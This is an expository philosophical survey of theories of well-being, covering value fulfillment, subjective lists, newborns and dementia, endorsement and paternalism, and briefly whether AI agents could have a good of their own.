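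Hawkins ranks the lives open to Savita by their dominant mood, from 0 for extremely negative to 10 for very positive. Below some point on this scale, a person's mood seriously distorts their sense of their own worth. Hawkins calls this point the limiting line and puts it at 5 for simplicity. Any life above the line is better for Savita than any life below it. Among lives above the line, her informed values determine which is better, so if she prefers one way of living at level 6 to another at level 8, the first is better for her. Among lives that don't rise above the line, a life with a higher mood level is always better for her, and her values matter only between lives at the same level. A life at level 5 is better for her than one at level 3, even if the second fits her values much better.

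Woodard classifies Hawkins's theory as a hybrid because the effect of improving either factor depends on the person's overall mood. The theory explains why Savita could be wrong about her own good, and it does so without appealing to a list of things she ought to want. But it gives no grounds for objecting to the icicle fanatic if he is reasonably cheerful, since Hawkins does not ask whether the things people value are worth valuing.

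The sharp line is also hard to defend. Suppose a composer could live just below it and write the music she cares about most, or just above it and do work she thinks pointless. Hawkins's theory implies that the second life is better for her, however small the difference in mood. Part of Hawkins's reason for giving mood priority is that depressed people judge their own lives badly. That reason does not apply if the composer makes the choice while well and knows what the low moods would be like. Only the suffering itself could then justify overruling her.

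## Value fulfillment and subjective lists

Hawkins has no list of things worth having, but does allow a bad enough mood to override what a person values. Other philosophers who do without objective goods give values the main role. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius argues that if a person's good is whatever they happen to want or enjoy, it is hard to see why well-being is worth aiming at, since someone may want only money and power. But if their good is independent of their psychology, it is hard to see why they should care about it. Tiberius therefore looks for a middle path, on which well-being is an ideal that comes from the person's own values.

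### Valuing, and which values count

For Tiberius, valuing something involves motivation, emotion and judgment working together. A woman who values being a parent plans to spend time with her daughter, feels joy when she does, and is disappointed when she misses a ballet recital. When she asks how well her life is going, she considers how well she is doing as a parent. A passing want, such as wanting a second slice of cake, doesn't figure in her plans or her view of her life in this way. Values are also more stable than wants, and we expect people to have reasons for them.

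According to Tiberius, a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfill values that suit their emotions, that can all be fulfilled together, and that they see as making their life go well. She calls such values appropriate, according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of her 2018 book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, and holds that any criticism of a value must come from within the person's own system of values. If someone with anorexia values being thin, for example, Tiberius can object that this value competes with their health and with staying alive, which every other value requires, without saying that thinness is worthless.

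The reviewer finds it unclear why values have to suit a person's emotions. A strong-willed ascetic might live by her principles although her feelings rebel against them. If inner conflict matters only because it makes success harder, her life goes well, because she succeeds anyway. But if people's feelings reveal what they really care about, fulfilling her emotional nature seems to be what matters, and her principles matter only so far as they express it. The reviewer also asks about a depressed person who values nothing. Tiberius says this person's life goes badly, but the person has no values that it could fail to fulfill. Hawkins can explain the case more easily, since on her theory a very low mood is enough to make a life go badly.

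### When work and family conflict

Bob, one of Tiberius's examples, cares most about meaningful work and family life, but doesn't have enough time for either. Suppose he is an architect with two young children, and his firm will make him a partner if he works most evenings and weekends.

On this theory, Bob should start by asking how the partnership is connected to what he values, rather than find his strongest value and devote everything to it. If he wants the partnership for the income, it is only a means, and there may be other ways to earn the money. If he wants it because designing buildings is his way of doing meaningful work, he should check that partners still design buildings.

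Bob also needs to know what would count as success. The standards come from his own values, but whether he meets them is a matter of fact. If being a good father means, to him, knowing his children well, he could wrongly believe he is succeeding when they hardly talk to him.

Finally, Bob has to consider the effects on everything else he values. Working all the time often brings little extra progress, and it would probably harm his health and reduce his enjoyment. Tiberius therefore expects someone like Bob to get more fulfillment overall from doing fairly well at both work and family than from abandoning either. Bob should probably turn down the partnership or ask for different terms.

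Sometimes no division of time will work, and a person has to reinterpret or change a value. Tiberius told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that one person may fulfill the value of music by playing at a high level and another by appreciating other people's performances. A player who loses the ability might do well to adopt the listener's standard. Bob could decide that a good father is one who pays the school fees, but this would work only if he went on believing that the standard matters to how his life goes. If he still feels that he is failing his children, he has changed only how he describes the value.

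It can be much harder to know what to do about a conflict. Joe, another of Tiberius's examples, is a gay evangelical Christian in a church that rejects his sexuality. A friend might want to talk him into joining a different church, but Joe may be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man would lead to damnation, or he may not care much about romance. Tiberius thinks it can make sense for a helper to override someone's values if those values are truly harmful, the person could change, the two have the right kind of relationship, and the helper knows enough to judge.

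### Success over a lifetime

Tiberius assesses fulfillment over a whole life. Something is good for Bob now if it contributes to one of the best lives open to him, and she thinks there will usually be several such lives, roughly equal in value. At twenty he might have done equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, but after twenty years as an architect, retraining as a doctor would offer much less. Before he had children, some of his best possible lives may have been childless, but now they almost certainly all involve his children being healthy and happy. Because these lives have no precise ranking, Bob may not be able to use the theory to choose between two reasonable job offers, but he can use it to see that taking a job he would hate is a mistake.

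The long view is also meant to explain self-sacrifice. Tiberius describes Dahlia, who gives all her time and money to fighting climate change. If this is what she values most, she seems to be giving up nothing. Tiberius replies that Dahlia gives up fulfillment over her whole life for what she values most at the moment. The reviewer doubts that this is always true, because Dahlia might be unable to live with herself if she did anything else. In that case, fighting climate change may be part of the best life available to her. Perhaps a choice can be a sacrifice even when every alternative would have been worse for the person, provided that she loses something as important as her health or her friends.

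### Raibley and Dorsey on what valuing is

That response to the problem of self-sacrifice comes from Jason Raibley, who has a related theory. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (Raibley 2010), he says that to value something is to have a favoring attitude toward it and stably identify with that attitude. People who identify with a desire approve of it as part of who they are and want to be, and do not experience it as alien. None of their other attitudes conflicts with it, and they treat it as justifying what they do. Many smokers do not identify with their craving for cigarettes, since they wish they did not have it.

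Considering whether a person identifies with a desire helps distinguish how important it is to her from how intensely it is felt. Someone waiting for ketchup in a restaurant may, for a few minutes, want it more intensely than she ever wants career success. A desire theory that measures benefit by felt intensity implies that getting the ketchup is very good for her. Raibley thinks this is absurd, because nobody regards a momentary desire for ketchup as representing who they are.

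Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, states a basic version of the theory, on which it is good for a person to knowingly realize one of their current values through their own activity. The more important the value is to them, the greater the benefit. He argues that this version is inadequate because it implies that Claudia, an attorney in an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, is doing rather well. Claudia has plenty of wealth and status, which she values more than happiness, but she is also stressed, anxious and mildly depressed.

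Raibley's solution is that doing well also requires a stable disposition to realize one's values. Physical and emotional health, good judgment and a reasonable amount of happiness make up this disposition, so he counts them all as good in themselves. He adds that a person's values should fit together and respond to experience. Claudia falls short because she is unhappy and keeps pursuing things that bring her little joy.

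One objection to Raibley's theory is that health is only a means to success. Heathwood's comparison of two men in comas, one with a slightly bruised kidney, seemed to show that health is not good in itself. Raibley can agree about those men, since neither will wake up and a healthy kidney does not dispose an unconscious, dying man to succeed at anything. The objection is harder to answer for someone who is awake and has things to do, because the theory then seems to treat something most people would call useful as a constituent of well-being.

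Raibley and Tiberius have since written a joint chapter, which the University of Kansas describes in *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* (2026). They hold that prizing something without inner conflict is directly good for a person, in addition to the good of realizing it. Raibley gives the example of spending the same money on gambling, a status symbol or a family vacation. He thinks these are not equally good for people, though a theory that counts only satisfied preferences could rate them equally.

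Dale Dorsey, who proposed the strict version of the resonance constraint, gives valuing an even larger role. On his view, something is good for a person if, and because, the person values it under the right conditions. Dorsey has argued that valuing something, in the relevant sense, means believing it is good for oneself rather than desiring it. This excludes passing wants, since a craving is not a belief about what is good.

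Raibley denies that judging something good is the same as valuing it, since people can value running a marathon without any view about whether marathons are objectively worthwhile. Dorsey can accept this example, because a runner may believe that running a marathon is good for her but not that it is objectively good. Raibley's other example is harder for Dorsey. A repressed gay man may judge that physical intimacy with women is worthwhile but have no desire for it, and Raibley says that the man does not value it. If judgment alone determines the man's good, such intimacy could benefit him, unless the "right conditions" would change his mind. Tiberius and Raibley have an easier answer, since both require more than a judgment.

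### Disowned desires and sincere values

Parfit describes an addict who wakes every morning wanting a drug that gives no pleasure. On Raibley's theory, taking the drug each day does not directly benefit the addict, who would rather not have the desire. Raibley says much the same about people who wash their hands compulsively or want revenge on other drivers. In each case, the desire conflicts with something the person cares about more.

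The man who counts blades of grass may have no such conflict. He may love counting, plan his days around it, and judge on reflection that it makes his life go well. Tiberius can ask whether counting interferes with his health or anything else he values. If it does not, she has to concede that his life could go well for him, and she makes the same concession about a contented slave. This is a large concession, but she cannot avoid it if criticism must begin from a person's own values.

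Raibley faces the problem in a more extreme form. He imagines a willing addict who values only the feelings she gets from pressing a button that stimulates her brain. She lives in a concrete bunker, connected to feeding tubes. Raibley replies that without other people or a changing environment, she may lose the ability to think about who she wants to be, and then she will no longer value anything. This is plausible for someone so isolated, but it does not apply to the grass counter, who has a job and walks in the park.

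Raibley also admits that a drug could benefit people if it made them truly value their next dose. He argues that any subjective theory must accept something similar, because we can imagine a drug that produces whatever attitude the theory relies on. He seems to be right, which gives subjectivists a reason to accept the result and others a reason to doubt subjectivism.

### Lin's subjective list

In *The Subjective List Theory of Well-Being* (2016), Eden Lin rejects the assumption that a subjectivist must believe in only one basic kind of good. He argues that subjectivists should accept a list of goods, each of which involves a favoring attitude. His own version, disjunctive desire satisfactionism, counts two things as good for a person: wanting something that is actually the case, and wanting something that the person believes is the case.

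Suppose Mara, who is away at sea, wants her brother's play to succeed. For her to benefit, an ordinary desire theory requires that the play succeed, while a belief-based desire theory requires only that she think it did.

| What happens | Ordinary desire theory | Belief-based desire theory | Lin's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It succeeds and she believes it did | Benefit | Benefit | Both goods |
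| It succeeds and she believes it failed | Benefit | No benefit | One good |
| It fails and she believes it succeeded | No benefit | Benefit | One good |
| It fails and she knows it | No benefit | No benefit | Neither good |

On the ordinary desire theory, Mara benefits from the play's success even if she believes it failed, because what she wanted has happened.

Lin's argument against the ordinary theory is about being pleased that something is so. Mara, for example, may be delighted all evening by false news of a triumph. Lin thinks a person is always better off during such a pleasure, other things being equal, and the ordinary theory cannot explain this when the news is false. A desire theorist could reply that Mara also wants to feel delighted, and that this desire is satisfied. But someone absorbed in good news about her brother may have no desires about her own feelings.

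The belief-based theory explains why Mara's delight is good for her, but it implies that she is no better off if the news is true than if it is false. Many people have the same complaint about Nozick's experience machine. Lin's list avoids both problems because false good news provides one of its goods and true good news provides both.

An objective list names goods such as friendship and knowledge, whereas Lin's list lets each person's desires determine what the goods are. The difference is less obvious with Fletcher's list, because Fletcher says that all his items involve favoring attitudes. Lin's stricter 2019 definition of subjectivism, which Fritts quotes in *Well-Being and Moral Constraints*, makes it clearer. On that definition, subjectivists hold that a thing is good for someone *because* it satisfies a favorable attitude, and that the strength of the attitude determines how good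 it is. Fletcher can say that friendship requires affection without accepting either claim.

Lin's version doesn't distinguish values from passing wants, so the addict's daily dose seems to count as a benefit again. A subjectivist could avoid this by replacing desires with values in both items on the list, but would then have to explain why people benefit from delights they don't value.

### Comparison with joint-necessity theories

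Tiberius's theory falls between theories that accept people's attitudes as they are and theories that ignore them. It is still subjectivist, because it holds that nothing is good for a person apart from what the person values. Unlike Adams and Kagan, she and Raibley therefore do not have to say which things are objectively good or explain what objective value is. They also have little trouble with the resonance constraint, since on their theories a person already cares about whatever benefits them.

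The main problem with these theories is that they imply that people benefit from fulfilling worthless values. A joint-necessity theorist can deny that counting grass benefits anyone, however sincerely the counter values it. The contrast is sharper with immoral values. Fritts discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's example of Jill, who has devoted her life to dancing. Hausman thinks that if Jill had to take a drug that moderately impaired either her thinking or her flexibility, she should probably keep her flexibility. Fritts then imagines a Jill who is equally devoted to cannibalism and has supportive cannibal friends. By the same reasoning, this Jill should prefer losing a leg to having soft teeth. Tiberius could look for a conflict between cannibalism and Jill's other values, but in the life Fritts describes, her values support one another.

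Value theories do better with Kraut's icicle fanatic, at least if he feels nothing. Tiberius can say that the fanatic does not fully value knocking down icicles, because valuing involves emotion. Raibley treats the fanatic's desire as a mere urge. This is less convincing, because a man who hires a crew and a fleet of trucks every winter has organized much of his life around that desire.

The theories divide differently over values a person has outgrown. Suppose Bob finally becomes a partner at fifty, when he no longer cares about being one. Raibley counts only current values, Tiberius requires Bob to still think that the standard matters, and Kagan requires pleasure. All three can therefore agree that the promotion does not in itself make Bob better off.

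The theories disagree about successes that Bob valued at the time. At thirty he was proud of a shopping mall he had designed, and at fifty he thinks it was a waste of effort. On Raibley's basic theory, the mall benefited him when he built it, and his later opinion does not change that. Tiberius's answer is less clear, because she assesses fulfillment over the long term and wants some stability in what people value. Kagan's answer would depend on whether the mall was any good. If it was, Bob's pride in it did benefit him, and he is now failing to appreciate something worthwhile. Otherwise, he has corrected a mistake. Joint-necessity theories can therefore treat a change in values as a discovery or a loss, which is an advantage because people often think of such changes that way. Raibley can say something similar only when the old value depended on false beliefs or the change ignored Bob's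 experience.

Joint-necessity theorists have trouble explaining why pleasures that people do not value, such as Ajay's dreams of sliding down a banister, do them any good. Dorsey has the same trouble if Ajay never judges that the dreams are good for him. Tiberius can point out that nearly everyone values enjoyment in general. Raibley counts a pleasure as directly good if the person identifies with it, if it is part of being happy, or if it is an appropriate response to success. He also allows that eating an apple on impulse can be slightly good for someone, as long as it does not clash with their values. Lin's list fits the dreams particularly well, because while Ajay is asleep he seems to be doing something he loves.

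Raibley's most difficult example is a woman who finds the idea of electrically induced ecstasy repugnant. Someone tricks her into spending the rest of her life connected to a stimulator, and the pleasure leaves her unable to reflect. If she wants the feeling while she has it, Lin's list implies that she benefits continually. Raibley thinks the pleasure may harm her, because it destroys her ability to pursue anything she cares about. His judgment about her life as a whole is very plausible, but the pleasure could still do her some good.

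Pallies would give unvalued pleasures more weight than Raibley does. Pallies holds that if someone is disposed to take pleasure in a thing, the thing itself is good for them, in addition to any good in the pleasure. A man who loves trashy television but thinks it beneath him would therefore benefit from watching it. He offers this only as an account of how attitudes make things good for people, and leaves open whether there are objective goods as well.

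## Infants, animals and people who cannot endorse their goods

A newborn baby enjoys warmth and milk but cannot judge, value or endorse anything. If nothing benefits people unless they value it, as Dorsey thinks, then nothing is good in itself for the baby, including warmth and milk. Dogs and some adults with severe cognitive impairments are in the same position. Yet things plainly go well or badly for all of them, which makes them what philosophers call welfare subjects.

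### Lin's argument from newborns

Lin (2017), in *Against Welfare Subjectivism*, used newborns to argue against nearly every existing form of subjectivism. Lin thinks we should test theories of well-being by what they imply about newborns. If a theory is false of them, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if its author intended it only for adults. Against a theory that requires valuing, the argument runs as follows:

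1. Some things are good in themselves for newborns.
2. Newborns cannot value anything.
3. The same theory of well-being is true of every welfare subject.
4. Therefore, it is false that a thing benefits a welfare subject only if that subject values it.

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise, because that would mean a contented baby is doing no better than one that feels nothing. But comfort is a safer example than health, because Heathwood's comparison of the two men in comas suggests that health is good only for what it makes possible. A baby's health may matter because sick babies suffer and may never grow up.

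The second premise is secure for valuing, which on Tiberius's account combines emotion, motivation and judgment. It is less secure for wanting, which matters because Lin's targets include desire theories. When a hungry newborn turns its head and searches for the nipple, some people will say it wants to be fed, and others will call the movement a reflex.

Lin calls the third premise invariabilism and defends it in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018), arguing that the great differences between welfare subjects don't support the natural expectation that different theories are true of them. Fanciullo adds that we don't seem to mean something radically different by "good for" when we talk about a baby's happiness and our own. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because "good diet" means the same thing for cows and cats, but only cows should eat grass. The comparison does help Lin in another way,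 since a single account covers both animals' diets: a good diet nourishes the animal that eats it. Invariabilists can likewise accept that different things benefit babies and adults. Their opponents have to say that no single account covers babies and adults in this way, and then explain why one theory should be true of babies and another of adults.

Lin also gives a more direct argument, about a being whose life is full of pleasure and of whom hedonism is true. The being gains the ability to form beliefs about value but has not yet formed any, and its pleasures stay the same. If well-being depends on such beliefs for anyone able to form them, the being's well-being drops to zero. It is hard to believe that gaining an ability could make it so much worse off.

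The argument threatens any theory that makes a sophisticated attitude necessary for benefit, whether or not the theory is subjectivist.

| Theory | What a newborn would need | Does a newborn have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dorsey's | A belief that something is good for it | No |
| Tiberius's | Values | No |
| Kagan's | Pleasure in a good that it believes to be good | No |
| Desire theory | A desire | Disputed |
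| Adams's | Enjoyment of something excellent | Probably |
| Raz's | Biological needs that someone meets | Yes |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Yes |
| Wall and Sobel's | An objective good or a liking | Yes |

Kagan could avoid Lin's argument by adopting Hurka's looser condition, which requires only that people enjoy a thing for the properties that make it good. A baby may enjoy the warmth and gentleness of its father's arms without any idea that warmth and gentleness are good. Adams can say that a baby who enjoys its milk is enjoying healthy life. Joint-necessity theories can therefore survive Lin's argument if engagement need not include a judgment.

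### Requiring only liking or attraction

Three examples will help test the replies to Lin: a newborn's health, the comfort of a dog asleep by a stove, and Rosa's pleasure in her brother's singing. Rosa is an adult who has had a severe cognitive impairment since birth. She cannot speak or make plans, but she laughs whenever he sings.

The simplest reply is to require a less sophisticated attitude. Fanciullo thinks that any being capable of well-being can find something attractive, even if it cannot value anything, which is one reason his engagement constraint requires only positive feeling. The dog and Rosa both meet it easily. Wall and Sobel's theory is less demanding still, because it allows an objective good to benefit someone who has no attitude toward it.

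Fanciullo says that health, like happiness, can be good for an infant that is unable to value it. But a proposed good fails his own test if anyone could have it without any positive feeling, and a baby could be perfectly healthy while unconscious. He could reply that health is good for the baby only as a means, which fits Heathwood's comparison. Anyone sure that health is good in itself for newborns should reject both Fanciullo's constraint and the stricter one.

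Pallies is more exact about what liking involves. On his account, someone takes pleasure in a thing if they have a pleasant experience that represents it. It is not enough for the thing to cause the pleasure. If solar flares made the dog feel good through some strange chain of causes, the dog would not be taking pleasure in them. The dog does seem to have a pleasant experience of lying somewhere warm, and for Pallies that is enough to make lying there good for it. The newborn presumably has no experience of being healthy, so it does not take pleasure in its health, even if its health causes most of its pleasant experiences. But Pallies leaves room for objective goods, so he can still count health as one.

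A condition that requires only liking no longer protects adults from having things they reject counted as benefits to them. A gambler who enjoys slot machines and despises himself for it, for example, has the required attitude. A theorist could keep some of that protection by holding that endorsement adds to a benefit for those capable of it. Liking would then be enough for Rosa and the dog to benefit, and an adult who both liked and endorsed an activity would benefit more. This would be a form of holism, but endorsement would no longer be necessary for a benefit.

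### Different theories for different subjects

Another reply is to reject invariabilism. Bruckner (2021), in *Human and Animal Well-Being*, proposes one desire theory for animals and another for humans. On the human theory, people benefit from satisfying desires for which they can offer reasons, a condition that animals don't have to meet.

Rosa and the newborn are human but cannot give reasons for anything. If the boundary between the two theories follows species, nothing benefits either of them, which is the result that critics of sophisticated theories wanted to avoid. The boundary would instead have to follow the ability to give reasons, so that the animal theory applied to Rosa and the newborn too. Rosa would then benefit from the singing she wants to hear. The newborn's health would still not count as a benefit, since the newborn has no desire to be healthy.

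Fanciullo cites Benjamin Yelle and Bruckner as holding that no single theory of well-being is true of both adults and infants. He observes that philosophers who hold this view tend to be sympathetic already to something like the strict resonance constraint, so they have a reason that others lack to accept several theories of well-being.

*In defence of welfare subjectivism* (Davies 2020) proposes a disjunctive subjectivism, on which a person's well-being depends on their judgments about what is intrinsically good or bad for them, or on their desires if they are incapable of such judgments. Davies doesn't use desires for everyone because of a paradox that Ben Bradley described. Suppose a man's only desire is that his life go badly. If it is going badly, he has what he wants, so it is going well. But if it is going well, his desire is frustrated, so it is going badly. Davies thinks that this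 paradox gives subjectivists reason to appeal to a complex attitude, that newborns give them reason to appeal to a simple one, and that his theory can satisfy both demands.

Davies's theory gives the same answers as the revised version of Bruckner's in all three examples. It can also be stated as a single rule for everyone, much like the rule that a good diet is one that nourishes the animal, so it may not conflict with invariabilism. But it still faces Lin's example of the being that gains an ability. Suppose a child's satisfied desires are worth 8 to her on Monday. On Tuesday she becomes able to judge what is good for her but has not yet judged anything, so her well-being falls to 0. A theorist could soften this by counting her desires at half their former weight, but her well-being would still fall by 4 because she gained the ability. Real children gain the ability slowly and start making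 judgments as they do, so none would suffer a sudden drop. But that doesn't explain why satisfying the same desires should do the child less good than before.

### Attitudes a subject would have

Railton's wording suggests a third reply, since he asked what people would find attractive if they were rational and aware. A newborn who understood what health is would surely want to be healthy.

Railton's account is hard to apply to newborns because a rational and well-informed newborn would be very unlike a real one. It would probably be bored by rattles, which real babies love. Railton could reply that the informed self chooses on behalf of the actual one, and would recommend rattles to a baby. But it would presumably recommend them because the baby enjoys them, in which case the baby's enjoyment explains the benefit without any need for the informed self.

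The other examples are no easier. Nobody can say what the dog would think of its place by the stove if it could reason. Without her impairment, Rosa might have loved physics, but that is no reason to think physics lectures would be good for her now. Hawkins's smaller idealization does better because it depends on how Rosa would respond if she were aware of something and nothing else about her changed. She would then respond by liking or disliking it, so this version relies on the same simple attitudes as Fanciullo's.

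### Dementia and earlier values

Appeals to a person's absent attitudes have a stronger basis when the person once had values of their own. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asked how much those values should count after someone develops dementia. If we consider only the patient's present condition, it is probably best for him to be as comfortable as possible. But we can also regard the dementia as one stage of a longer life and ask what would make that whole life better, and the two answers may conflict. For example, a patient may be anxious to have care that would make him a serious burden on his family, although his life as a whole might be better if he were not one.

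Dworkin assumes that the patient is still the same person. Some philosophers think that a person ceases to exist once no important connections of memory and personality remain. Dworkin disagrees, but admits that many of his conclusions would fail if they were right.

In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. People have an experiential interest in things they enjoy as experiences, such as a good meal or a walk in the woods. They have a critical interest in what makes their life as a whole a success, such as being close to their children, and they think it would be a mistake not to care about it. Someone with advanced dementia can still enjoy a meal but can no longer form a view of their life as a whole. Dworkin thinks the critical interests they formed earlier still count.

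Dworkin's best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, had visited and written about. Margo read mystery novels, but her place in the book jumped at random from day to day. She painted the same picture again and again, loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and seemed to Firlik one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that years earlier, when she was fully competent, Margo signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. He thinks that her autonomy and her best interests both favor following the document, though he allows that there might be other reasons to treat her.

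In the 1986 paper, Dworkin argues that the main point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own values, which includes deciding what will happen when they can no longer do so. He rejects the idea that we respect people's choices because they know best what is good for them, since we also respect choices that people know to be bad for them, such as continuing to smoke. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and then begs for one. Dworkin thinks that if the man is competent, we should give it to him, even if we are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin thinks the transfusion would violate his autonomy, because he did not change his mind while he was in charge of his own life.

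Unlike the Witness, Margo will never recover and be appalled. In any case, an argument about autonomy cannot show that an early death would be good for her, since Dworkin himself thinks respecting autonomy can mean letting people act against their own interests. Hawkins's version of the resonance constraint counts against the claim that it would be good for her, because nothing in Margo now responds to the values her death would serve. Dworkin could say that the benefit goes to her life as a whole, or to the earlier Margo who wanted it, much as some desire theorists think people can benefit from satisfied desires they never learn about. But she would still lose years she would have enjoyed.

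The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gave more weight to those years in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take life as it comes. She also argued that people who sign such documents may know little about what living with dementia will be like for them. This second point barely weakens the argument from autonomy, because Dworkin already accepts that people are poor judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered. It is a much stronger objection to the claim that dying would be in Margo's interests, since she may be content in a condition she expected to make her miserable.

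The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned whether patients like Margo have stopped valuing things. Dworkin requires an ability to see particular decisions in the context of a whole life, which severe memory loss destroys. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska argued that valuing requires much less. A person values something if, for example, they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or if their self-respect depends on how well they live up to it. One of her examples is Dr. B, a man with Alzheimer's who had little interest in the group activities at his day center but cared a great deal about helping with a research project, which he thought worthwhile. Patients like Dr. B may need help to act on their values, but they still have values, so others can respect them without looking to their past wishes for instructions.

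If Jaworska is right, many people with dementia can meet even a fairly demanding resonance constraint. It is harder to tell whether Margo can. If she would think it a mistake to stop caring about her painting, she values it. If painting is only a pleasant way to pass the afternoon, she may have no present values to weigh against the document. Even then, her enjoyment would satisfy Fanciullo's constraint. Her earlier self might have despised such a life, but that does not make the afternoon any less pleasant for her now.

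### Alienation in the debate on AI welfare

The disagreement about whether engagement requires feeling also arises in the debate over AI systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use Railton's requirement to support desire theories over objective lists. They argue that, on many theories of desire, language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and the ability to plan, already have desires. In their view, an agent with desires can meet Railton's requirement even if it is not conscious. A non-conscious agent could not meet Fanciullo's version, which requires engagement to feel positive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do consider Heathwood's suggestion that only genuine attraction counts, and propose that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches the action by reasoning from its basic goals rather than through something like compulsion.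 This would exclude Radio Man's urge to turn on radios, but it is not clear that it supplies the appeal that was missing in his case.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, ask whether an AI system without feelings could have a conception of its own good. They don't think that current systems have the necessary capacities, but they reject the objection that nothing could be good for such a system because it would feel nothing about anything. They point out that some objectivists think alienated people can still benefit, and that some versions of the constraint require only that a good fit an agent's values and pursuits. Their main reply is that the worry about alienation comes from agents' authority over their own good, so it would be perverse to use that worry to overrule a system that can state and revise its own view of what is good for it. Newborns give us a reason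 to doubt this reply, because it would be alienating to insist that a baby benefits from something that only distresses it, even though the baby has no view of its own good to overrule.

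## Endorsement as an argument against paternalism

A requirement of endorsement has an obvious political use for adults who can judge how their lives are going. In 1986 the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law that made sodomy a crime. In *Comunidade Liberal*, a translation of a 1989 essay, Dworkin (2010) considers several arguments for using the criminal law in this way, including a paternalistic one. People who believe that gay men and lesbians lead degrading lives might think that campaigning for laws against gay sex serves gay people's interests.

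Liberals often object to paternalism on the ground that people have a right to make their own mistakes. Dworkin argued more ambitiously that paternalism fails by its own standard of improving people's lives, because no part of a person's life makes it better for them unless they endorse that part. If this endorsement constraint is true, forcing people into a life they don't endorse does them no good, even if the same life would be good for someone who endorsed it.

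### What people want and what they should want

Dworkin directed this argument at only some forms of paternalism. He distinguished volitional well-being, which improves when people get what they happen to want, from critical well-being, which improves when they get what they should want. He wanted to sail well, for example, but didn't think his life would have been worse if sailing had never interested him. Closeness to his children, by contrast, was one of the critical interests he later discussed in connection with dementia.

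A law that makes drivers wear seat belts is volitional paternalism. Lawmakers assume that drivers want to avoid injury and force them to do something that serves that aim. Dworkin's objection was to critical paternalism, the attempt to give people better lives than the ones they think good.

*Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994), a critique of Dworkin, questions the boundary between volitional and critical paternalism. It suggests that if a ban on unsafe ski runs is volitional because skiers want to enjoy themselves and stay alive, a ban on immoral ways of life could be volitional too, since people looking for the best way to live presumably want a good one. Dworkin could answer that the skier and the legislator agree about what would count as failure. Nearly every skier regards a broken neck as a disaster, but a gay man who is happy with his partner does not regard the relationship as one.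 This answer works less well for skiers who know the risk and think it worth taking, because for them the ban looks like critical paternalism.

### Whether unendorsed goods count for anything

Suppose a life of worship is the best life, and a government makes Ines, an atheist, attend services on evenings when she would rather play chess. On what Dworkin called the additive view, worship improves her life whatever she thinks of it, but would improve her life more if she endorsed it. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin accepted, worship does not improve her life unless she endorses it.

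Suppose worship is worth 6, chess is worth 1, and endorsing either adds 4. On the additive view, Ines gets 6 from the services she rejects and would have got 5 from the chess she believes in, so the government has helped her unless the compulsion does other damage. On the constitutive view, she gets 0 from the services and loses the 5 from chess. Only the constitutive view implies that imposing a good on someone who doesn't endorse it always fails, since on the additive view the result depends on the amounts involved.

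*Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček 2021) explains that Hurka draws the same contrast between a strong and a weak endorsement thesis. Hurka accepts that endorsement can add a great deal to an activity's value, but finds it absurd that an activity loses all its value when the person doesn't believe in it. Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon were all dissatisfied with works that are extraordinary by any standard. These examples show less than they seem to, because the value of a novel is not the same as its author's well-being. Someone can think *The Trial* is a masterpiece and still doubt that it did Kafka any good while he thought it a failure.

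Dworkin's example was a misanthrope whom many people love but who considers their love worthless. It is hard to see what he gains from it, just as it was hard to see what Ira gained from his friendships. But unlike Ira, who felt nothing, the misanthrope might feel a good deal. If he brightens whenever visitors arrive but still thinks affection is worthless, Fanciullo and Hawkins would both allow that the visits benefit him, though Dworkin would not.

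This difference matters for paternalism. Ines might come to love the hymns and still think the services are nonsense. If a good requires only enjoyment, forcing her to attend may well have benefited her. An argument against paternalism therefore needs the constraint to require a favorable judgment, which is the version that has the most difficulty accounting for ordinary pleasures. Cases like those of Ira and Doualy don't establish that version, because a requirement of liking or enjoyment explains them equally well.

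### Integrity and living from the inside

Dworkin defended the constitutive view with what he called the challenge model. Clayton's *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (2002) describes living well on this model as responding in the right way to the right challenge. The performance counts, including the person's motives, as well as what it produces. If a teacher moves a pupil's fingers over the piano keys, the right notes come out but the pupil hasn't played anything. Ines's attendance is a little like that, because she does what a worshipper does but not for a worshipper's reasons.

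The model also makes ethical integrity necessary for living well. People have integrity when they are convinced that their life is appropriate in its central features and that no other life they might lead would be a plainly better response to their circumstances. Someone who believes she should be leading a different life therefore gains nothing from her current one, however well she lives it. Dworkin did not think integrity was sufficient, though. Playing the piano might improve the life of someone who sees its value, but being a couch potato might not, even for someone who endorses it. His account therefore resembles a joint-necessity theory in which the required engagement is a judgment.

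Clayton separates integrity from another good that Dworkin valued, which is working out for oneself what makes a life worth living. A person can have integrity without this other good. For example, a woman whose parents pushed her into medicine may now be certain that it is the right life for her, and so identify with a life she did not choose.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka has a simpler version of the argument. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), he defended state neutrality between conceptions of the good life. He later wrote, in a passage quoted by Sládeček, that "No life goes better by being led from the outside". On this view, a life improves only if people lead it from the inside, by their own beliefs about value, so a policy that bypasses those beliefs is self-defeating.

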